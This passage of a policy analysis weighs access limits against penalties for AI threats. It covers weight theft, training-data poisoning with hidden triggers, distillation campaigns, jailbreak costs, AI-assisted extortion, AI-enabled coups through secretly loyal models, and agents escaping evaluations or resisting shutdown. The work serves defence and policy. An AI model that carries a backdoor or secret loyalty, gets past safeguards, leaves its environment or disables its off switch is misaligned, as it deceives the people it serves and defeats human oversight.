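| Developer's security | Chance of success | Cost of attack | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 5 | 10% | 3,150 |
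| Better protection only | 50% | 30 | 10% | 1,700 |
| Better protection and detection | 50% | 30 | 40% | 425 |

No government could credibly threaten the first penalty over a stolen file, but one might credibly threaten the last. In this example, an attack still succeeds half the time if it goes ahead, so the security that makes the threat credible would be a poor substitute for the threat itself.

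But detection often comes late. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, hackers hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They used it to spy on more than 200 of them and went unnoticed for about 14 months, according to Nevo. A thief with that much time could copy a model's weights, use them and build on them before the developer knew there was anyone to punish.

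### Sabotage that nobody notices

Theft leaves the developer's copy of the weights intact, whereas covert sabotage damages it. Until the developer notices the damage, it can neither repair the model nor ask its government to retaliate. A system that fully met SL5 on RAND's scale would still be partly exposed to sabotage, because the scale covers only theft. For example, a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still train the model on corrupted data from the public web.

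Earlier research generally assumed that a saboteur must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, very large training sets would help protect developers against such corruption, because that share becomes an impractical amount of data for a saboteur to control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger ones received proportionally more data. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared.

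A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of that data, a saboteur would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained finished models further.

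The finding weakens the idea that size protects a model, but it is weaker evidence about whether a state could cripple a rival's project. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so this kind of sabotage would give the saboteur a hidden way to change the model's behavior but would not slow the rival's research. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the extensive further training that developers give a model before release. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

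A hidden switch is also a poor deterrent. To threaten a rival with it, the saboteur would have to reveal that it exists, and the rival would then look for it or retrain the model. The proposal that states restrain each other through sabotage therefore cannot rely much on the kind that is hardest to detect.

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage, because the saboteur must choose the poisoned data first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Backups are more useful the earlier the developer detects the damage. Suppose a saboteur corrupts a 90-day training run on day 10. A developer that notices on day 15 can return to a copy saved just before the damage and lose five days. If it notices on day 85, it loses 75 days, and if it never notices, it releases the damaged model.

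Secrecy weakens punishment more than it weakens recovery. The defender in the earlier example noticed 80 per cent of attacks and punished 24 per cent of attackers. If it noticed only 10 per cent of attacks, it would punish 3 per cent of attackers. Spending on checking data and monitoring training therefore supports both forms of deterrence, whereas a heavier penalty does almost nothing to deter an attack that remains secret.

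Covert sabotage is costlier and less well understood than some accounts suggest. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* calls poisoning a rival's data a low-cost method of sabotage and says cyberattacks on data centres leave less evidence of who acted than physical strikes do. The article reports on a study by Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, which does not test either claim. Clancy and Naugle map how chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers limit a country's AI industry, and treat each as a possible target for a rival. Their map includes no estimates of cost or effect, and they leave poisoned data and compromised chip supplies for later work.

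The map is more useful for deciding what to protect. A country with plenty of chips but too little water or electricity cannot run all of them, and some of these resources take longer to replace than others. A saboteur may therefore gain most by attacking whichever resource is already scarce.

### The model-copying campaigns

The best public test of developers' defences and government threats involves distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation falls short of theft and is common and often legitimate, but the leading American companies forbid competitors to use their models this way and do not offer them in China.

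In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed large attempts to copy their models. Anthropic said three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as reported in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours.

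The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which may explain why closing them achieved so little. If a new account cost $20 (an invented price), replacing one would have added 3 cents to each exchange. Catching every account ten times sooner would raise that to 30 cents, still cheap for training data that would otherwise require expensive research.

Just Security concludes that private defences cannot change the copiers' incentives and that the US government should impose penalties in stages. The government would first put the companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires sellers to obtain a licence before supplying them. It would then restrict cloud computing and sanction the individuals involved, and finally freeze the companies' assets and dealings. At each stage it would tell the companies what they had to do to have the penalties eased. A penalty deters only if the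 attacker can avoid it by stopping, and this plan meets that condition.

The US government issued threats but was slower to act on them. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators, who defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for copying.

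The copying continued. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of it in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and said that the Chinese government probably knew. According to the agencies, Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released months after the February disclosures. Some details in the advisory are unreliable. For instance, the agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release that model until August 2025. But a separate Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times published in November, found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use.

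Developers meanwhile tried to make copying less rewarding. The three agencies advised them to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected copying, so that the copied data would be less useful. This reduces the attacker's gain even if the account stays open, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic added safeguards that make it harder to extract a model's reasoning.

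Some evidence suggests that such defences began to work. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that in late November Z.AI, one of the six companies, was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation were increasingly effective. One source is thin support, and Z.AI still released a smaller model that month. The delay also doesn't show that Z.AI stopped trying to distil models.

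The United States put Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, yet the agencies say that by mid-2026 the company had collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from GPT-5.5. The listing did not prevent the copying, but it was a punishment for something else. It may even have weakened later threats, since a company already on the list has less to fear from the threat of being listed.

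The heaviest American measure, a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. But the rule applies to Chinese companies in general, so a company would apparently gain nothing by giving up copying. The rule works by withholding the means to compete, and it may make copying more attractive, because distillation lets a developer with few chips avoid some of the computing that original research would need.

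The 2026 record is a fairly good test of repeatedly blocking accounts, which failed to stop determined companies from copying models. It barely tests penalties for copying, because the US government threatened them for months without imposing any. It also doesn't show how well strong security would protect a model's weights, since the companies used distillation, which doesn't require access to them. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and if developers keep making it less productive, a state that relies on it will have more reason to try to steal the weights.

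## Whether access limits or penalties do more against customers' misuse

A customer who wants help with extortion or hacking needs only an account, and the victims usually have no connection to the developer. But the developer runs the AI system, so it can refuse a request, read the records afterwards and close the account. It may also be able to tell the police who opened the account.

### From refusals to vetted users

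The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A determined user can often disguise a request's purpose, so developers add filters, also called classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can change a filter without retraining the model.

In computer security, filters also block a lot of honest work, because defenders test a system by attacking it. Suppose criminals send 100 of every 100,000 security requests, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of theirs and 2 per cent of everyone else's. The filter then stops 95 criminal requests and 1,998 honest ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic blocks many "dual-use" security requests by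 default but lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for an exception.

Identity checks let a developer relax its filters for people it has reason to trust. Individuals in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme must show a government identity document and pass know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 2026 they must also log in with a physical security key or go back to standard access. A criminal could gain more from a vetted user's account than from an ordinary one, and the key makes vetted accounts harder to steal.

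The last step is to reserve some functions for a small group. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates this with a request for a program that exploits a published software flaw. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses. The version for vetted defenders writes the program but won't run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to selected defenders of critical infrastructure, writes the program and runs it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often and did not expect it to be much more capable.

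In August 2026 OpenAI offered security firms two tiers of access, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks that test a client's systems. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the firms use the models on their clients' behalf, without giving the clients direct access. In October Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three, which the table summarises from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

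| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking software flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing programs that exploit flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

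Anthropic forbids extortion in every tier, normally keeps records of what members do, and can withdraw access at any time. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

Vetting does not help if an outsider gets in through a trusted partner. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to a small group. The intruders reportedly came through a vendor's systems. This is one brief report, but in a scheme with many partners, the same thing could happen through any of them.

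### What it costs to get past the safeguards

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test developers' safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. According to the UK government, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. That gain applies to certain kinds of harmful request, and the experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

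The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

Protection varies widely by request and provider. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI tester says the team might need 30 minutes to defeat one provider's latest model and five hours to defeat another's. Companies have concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, and the safeguards against some others take only about ten minutes to get past. Safeguards are probably weaker against abusive and threatening messages, which require no technical knowledge and can look much like ordinary writing. A customer who wants to intimidate someone may therefore meet less resistance than one who wants to break into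 a bank.

In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI describes running 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, using techniques that were already public. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200.

That last figure is a minimum, because nobody knows what a successful search would have cost. But the attacks were deliberately basic, so the result does not show that either model would withstand AISI's experts, who had broken GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor in a working day.

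These figures are for professional testers. A novice might never find a jailbreak, or might copy someone else's in a minute. How quickly the developer fixes a weakness therefore matters as much as how hard it was to find. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for jailbreaks, and says it reproduces and fixes those that people report. Its stated aim is to make malicious use at scale harder, which is more modest than stopping every misuser.

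### Closing accounts

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a cybercriminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them (Anthropic, 2025). The victims included health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025). The criminal did not encrypt the victims' files, so backups were little help.

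OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that one person could now carry out an operation that might otherwise have required a team. AI therefore reduces the resources that extortion requires as well as improving its chance of success, and people who could not have recruited accomplices can now attempt it.

Anthropic closed the accounts only after the criminal had attacked at least 17 organisations (Tenable, 2025). It then built a tailored filter and a new detection method for this kind of activity. The attacks took place within about a month, so if they were evenly spread, closing the accounts after a week would have spared about 13 of the 17 victims.

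In the same case, detection and the cost of a jailbreak reinforce each other. Suppose one victim in ten pays $75,000, so each attack brings in $7,500 on average, and the criminal must spend $14,200 on a new jailbreak after every ban. If the criminal attacks 17 victims before each ban, the profit is $113,300. With four victims it falls to $15,800, and with one the criminal loses $6,700. The cost of a jailbreak alone would hardly have mattered to this criminal, whose smallest ransom demand was more than five times that amount.

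Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes other misusers, including North Koreans who used AI to fraudulently obtain and keep remote jobs, a seller of AI-written ransomware, and a Chinese attacker who used Claude at nearly every stage of an operation. Anthropic's systems automatically disrupted one North Korean malware campaign. In November 2025 the company disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

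Such reports cover only the people a company caught, so they can't show what share went undetected. People may also continue the misuse after their accounts are closed, as the model-copying campaigns of 2026 showed.

An anonymous customer who is banned loses a few dollars and a few minutes, but a verified customer has more to lose. A security firm that misused Red Team Access could lose the tool for all 75 of its approved testers, and it could not easily come back under another name. Identity checks are usually used to keep criminals out, but they also make a ban a serious punishment for customers who pass them. Forged or borrowed identities weaken both effects.

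### Police, courts and sanctions

A developer that refers a customer to the police can supply evidence that burglary victims seldom have, such as payment details and a record of every request. This should make an arrest more likely, and research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A special penalty for using AI would add little deterrence if nobody expected to face it.

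Courts have begun to punish some of this conduct. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended three-year sentence to a man who had used generative AI to create malware. He had no support from a criminal organisation and lived where the police could arrest him.

In the North Korean job fraud, courts can punish local helpers even when the main offenders are out of reach. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans pose as remote workers in the United States. She had kept their work computers in her home. The prosecution did not depend on AI, and the workers themselves stayed free. It may still have made the fraud harder, since each such scheme needs somebody in the United States to receive the computers. Sanctions can similarly target the companies and bankers that handle the money.

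No published study appears to have measured whether any of these penalties has reduced AI-assisted crime. The same goes for refusals, filters and identity checks. AISI and FAR.AI measured how much effort an expert needs to get past a safeguard, which is evidence of how well it blocks misuse. Neither counted how many real criminals gave up, moved to another model or committed the same crime without AI.

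Developers have some of the data needed to compare access limits with penalties, because they can count attempted misuse before and after a company tightens its checks. Researchers would also need records of crimes committed with open-weight models, which no developer can observe.

### What a few months are worth

A person refused by one company can try another. FAR.AI's figures suggest that in July 2026 a criminal could save more than $14,000 by choosing the least protected of the four models. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard that would reduce that saving if all the companies followed it, much as compulsory immobilisers left thieves with fewer cars that were easy to steal.

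Standards for online services cannot cover an open-weight model that a criminal runs on their own computers. Once the weights are public, users can undo the model's refusal training, and the developer can no longer monitor them, filter all their requests or ban them from using it. Some users will still rent the model from a hosting company, which could apply its own checks, but those who want to avoid the checks can run it privately.

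Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, by about four months overall according to Epoch AI. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 that gap was six to ten months. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's testers. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

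The gap may be wider after a sudden advance. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump it saw in two closed models in April 2026. That July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

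Access limits on the best closed models therefore give defenders a few months in which most criminals have to use weaker models. AISI calls this preparation time. Defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals can exploit them with an open model. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that this advantage might narrow.

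The delay's value depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws that the new models can find, and repairs 40 a week. It fixes about 700 within four months and all of them within seven. If it can make no repairs during a two-week wait for approval to use the less restricted model, it loses 80 repairs. Strict vetting keeps criminals away from the model but also reduces the time defenders have to make repairs.

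Defenders have already used early access in an emergency. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in free use of its models. It says teams reviewed code and settings, wrote fixes and confirmed they worked while the water kept flowing. OpenAI has an interest in making its products look good, and its account does not show how the utilities would have done without them.

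Many organisations will need to do more than repair their software. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected its newest simulated company network to defeat every model released in 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. AISI tested it without the public version's safeguards, so the result is a warning about what criminals could do if an open-weight model became equally capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised businesses to take outdated systems offline and to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Disconnecting an old system protects it from attackers using any model, including an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

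### Casual users, gangs and their protectors

Casual misusers are the easiest to discourage, whether by access limits or penalties. Someone who is curious, or angry with a former employer, stands to gain little and may stop at the first refusal. Such people often use an account in their own name and live where the police can find them, so a warning or a ban is also a credible threat. Access limits are still the better first measure, because they apply to every request and don't require the police to investigate thousands of minor cases.

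Organised criminals may find a jailbreak worth the effort because they can use it against many victims, and they can switch to an open-weight model if it is good enough. Access limits slow them and delay their use of the best tools. A gang based in a country that cooperates with foreign police has reason to fear arrest, especially if the developer's records lead investigators to it. Against these criminals, each approach depends on the other, because investigators may have nobody to arrest without identity checks and monitoring, and a banned gang can try another provider if its members aren't arrested.

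Members of a gang sheltered by a foreign government have little to fear from an indictment unless they travel, but the government may respond to pressure. In January 2022 Russia arrested suspected members of the REvil ransomware gang after an American request, but cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. A government that no longer wants anything from the victim's country has little reason to hand over the criminals it shelters, and it can supply them with computers to run open-weight models. The access limits and the repairs made during the delay remain useful against such a gang whether or not the government cooperates.

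## Attackers whom a penalty cannot reach

A ransomware gang can escape punishment by living under a government that shelters it, and people who seize a government can escape by taking over the police and courts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They worry most about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. Their concern is future AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and they want protections in place before it arrives.

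### When success brings immunity

In the attacker's sum, pB − C − qL, the chance of punishment q did not depend on whether the attack succeeded. In a coup it does. If the state can punish only plotters who fail, the sum becomes

pB − C − (1 − p)rL

where r is the chance that the state punishes a plotter who fails. A higher chance of success now helps the plotter twice. Suppose power is worth 1,000, the attempt costs 20, the penalty is 1,000 and r is 90 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of success, the plotter expects to lose 540. With a 50 per cent chance, the plotter expects to gain 30. Of that change of 570, 300 comes from the better chance of winning and 270 from the smaller expected penalty.

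The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter this plotter, first if success brings immunity and then if the state could punish the plotter even after a success.

| Chance of success | Penalty needed if success brings immunity | Penalty needed if winners face punishment too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 33 |
| 20% | 250 | 200 |
| 50% | 1,067 | 533 |
| 80% | 4,333 | 867 |
| 95% | 20,667 | 1,033 |

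Many states already threaten coup plotters with decades in prison or death, so they have little room to increase the penalty. They can do more by making a coup less likely to succeed. Cutting the chance of success from 80 to 20 per cent reduces the penalty needed for deterrence to about a seventeenth of what it was, and existing law may already impose a penalty that large.

Foreign governments might still punish successful plotters, for example with sanctions. But Davidson and colleagues fear that a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually give the plotters control over the rest of the world.

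### How AI could replace accomplices

Coup plotters have always needed help, and the people they ask may refuse or expose the plot. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is about 12 per cent. If AI systems replace 18 of them, the chance that the other two both go along is 81 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. The most open way is for a leader to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders.

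A less visible method is to build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Researchers have used poisoned documents to plant hidden triggers, but a secretly loyal system would go further by pursuing its master's interests flexibly in new situations. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's AI research to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because doing so would take a lot of technical work and the resulting deception would be crude.

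Plotters might also gain exclusive access to the most capable models, which could advise them on political strategy or break into military networks. A company might withhold such models from the public for good safety reasons while its chief executive demanded unmonitored use. If AI systems took over AI research, few employees would need access, and a small lead over other companies could grow quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the most extreme result a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides every existing authority. That person could be the company's leader, or an engineer or outside hacker who had inserted a backdoor.

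How well the threat of punishment deters a plot depends on who is plotting. A company executive faces a government that can watch the company and arrest its leaders, whereas a head of government may control the prosecutors from the start. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader account for just 8 or so percentage points, mainly because the company's own government could stop the attempt. The estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and they rest largely on one author's intuition. But the ranking is plausible, and it suggests that protections inside government matter at least as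 much as those inside companies.

### Dividing control

Institutional hardening is meant to make plotters need accomplices again. Davidson and colleagues would have one team write a model's rules, another turn those rules into training data and a third train the model. Several people would review all the code. The developer would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, so that anyone could later check the weights for tampering. The vetting and weight security used against foreign spies help here too, but these controls must also bind the most senior executives, who can normally overrule the security staff.

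In the armed forces, no single official would command enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several people or need approval from several senior officials.

Audit logs make misuse harder to hide. A single request for help with a coup may look like ordinary lobbying or security work, so reviewers need to see patterns across many sessions. If they have a 5 per cent chance of recognising each suspicious session, they have a 99 per cent chance of noticing a plotter who needs 100 sessions, but only a 5 per cent chance of noticing one who needs a single illegal order to a military robot. Even then, the review may come too late. Companies also have a reason to keep fewer records, because a court could demand them as evidence.

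It is hard for outsiders to judge how far developers had adopted these controls by late 2026. Gekker and colleagues still listed protocols for auditing AI companies among the work to be done that year. The main shared commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. All four are voluntary, but IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

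The accord would divide some authority within companies, but its stated concerns are mainly hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that behave in unintended ways. A model that helped a company's chief executive seize power would not fall under the last concern, because it would be doing what its controller intended.

### Outside evaluators and rival developers

An outside evaluator can catch a secret loyalty only with enough access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. A company could therefore satisfy it with a much shallower inspection.

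Legislation could make audits compulsory. The Frontier Act, which six House members introduced in July, would have the government license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It had not become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one sponsor was adding audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build new models. Those duties would cover the stage at which an executive could most easily pass a secret loyalty from one generation of models to the next. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), senators separately discussed sending government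 auditors to test companies' products, but Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

Some AI companies already publish their own rules for how their models should behave. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, quote Anthropic's rule that its model should not privilege the company's interests and OpenAI's rule that its assistant must never pursue an agenda of its own. They also found that some AI systems play down controversies about their creators. This is far milder than a secret loyalty, but it is a reason to test for favouritism instead of relying on what a company publishes.

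Several developers with comparable models can check one another. Governments could buy military systems from more than one of them, and one company's AI could look for hidden loyalties in another's. In 2026 this protection came from competition, and no rule preserved it. Several American companies had leading models, and the best open-weight models were not far behind. A merger of the leading projects under government control would remove much of this protection. It could still reduce other dangers, since a single project might guard its weights better and face less pressure to race.

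Spreading access widely is also risky, because a capability that helps one group resist a coup may help another start one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that safety depends on accountability and on whether people can challenge decisions. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share different capabilities with different people. They would give the public strategic advice where possible, give hacking tools first to people who defend critical systems, and keep weapons research restricted and overseen by several government bodies.

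### People who can raise the alarm

All these checks work better if employees can report a plot without losing their jobs. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A 1989 law already protects most federal civil servants, so the gap is largest inside the companies, where an engineer might be the only person outside a plot who saw the evidence.

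Whistleblowing will also become less useful as AI replaces staff, because fewer people will see what their leaders are doing. Davidson and colleagues suggest configuring AI systems to alert several independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. But a system secretly loyal to the plotters would not send the alert.

### Leaders who can change the rules

The obvious objection is that the people these rules restrain can often remove them. A chief executive can rewrite company policy, and a president with a compliant legislature can change the law. The leaders who signed the accord hold the positions that most worry Davidson and colleagues.

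They accept that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but give several reasons to expect some to survive. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Removing shared authority takes power from other people, who may resist. Safeguards that barely slow research are also harder to attack as wasteful. And many leaders may consider a coup only if an easy chance appears, so safeguards could keep them from ever intending one.

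The argument about contracts is the weakest of these. Competition keeps any one company from dominating the government, but it also lets a head of state choose among suppliers, and only one of them has to drop its restrictions. The argument about shared authority is stronger if the people who share it are independent. If removing a safeguard requires the consent of three bodies, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, all three will agree only one time in eight. If the leader appoints all three, they are likely to decide the same way, and the chance that all agree may be close to one in two, or higher.

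Some historical evidence suggests that removable rules can last. American presidents after Washington mostly followed his example of serving no more than two terms, although no law required it until after Franklin Roosevelt had broken with it. The record of government AI is less encouraging. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares systems across political regimes and finds that weak oversight and "symbolic safeguards" can further authoritarian control in democracies too, even when the technology is not especially advanced.

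Governments can make safeguards harder to remove by choosing rules that take effect without a new decision. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends sunset clauses that automatically end emergency uses of AI, along with public reporting and independent boards that can withdraw permission. Under a sunset clause, an emergency system ends unless the leader who wants to keep it wins a vote, so its opponents can wait for it to expire.

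### Whether threats can deter AI agents

A plotter also has to trust the AI. Davidson and colleagues warn that a system that only pretended to share the plotter's aims might help with a coup and then take power itself. This risk acts as a penalty even if the coup succeeds, but it deters only plotters who doubt their own AI.

An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, could pose the same danger without a person planning it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, in 2026 Anthropic reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environments.

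In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that threats would work on a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence needs an opponent that perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid them. They think such an AI is unlikely to have the incentives this requires. If it could also copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect.

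This argument combines two different obstacles. An AI may not respond to penalties at all, in which case L is effectively zero. Or it may respond to them but be out of reach, like a terrorist group that cannot be located. Generous and colleagues describe the AI as "self-preserving", which fits the second obstacle better, because a system that acts to avoid being shut down has something to lose. Redundancy would protect such an attacker, though, by making the threat hard to carry out. If the AI had ten copies, and investigators had a 90 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, they would have only a 35 per cent chance of deleting them all, assuming the searches were independent.

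Even a credible threat might fail if the AI expected people to shut it down no matter how it behaved. The AI would gain nothing by obeying, and the threat might give it a reason to hide or disable the off switch.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks it would be much harder for an AI to overthrow governments by military force than many safety researchers suppose, though he regards poorly controlled military AI as already a serious danger. If he is right, a failure of deterrence would be less catastrophic, but this does not answer the argument about deterrence itself.

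Generous and colleagues recommend monitoring, including experiments on a computer cut off from other networks, and teams ready to respond if an AI escapes control. They also want more secrecy about detection methods, because developers currently train models on public descriptions of those methods. These measures would make an AI's escape less likely to succeed, whether or not threats deterred it.

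Penalties can still influence the people who build and release agents. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act would allow civil or criminal penalties for companies that defied an order to suspend development, and that another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. A company that fears a heavy fine has a reason to test its agents and limit what they can reach, even if the law does not deter the agents.
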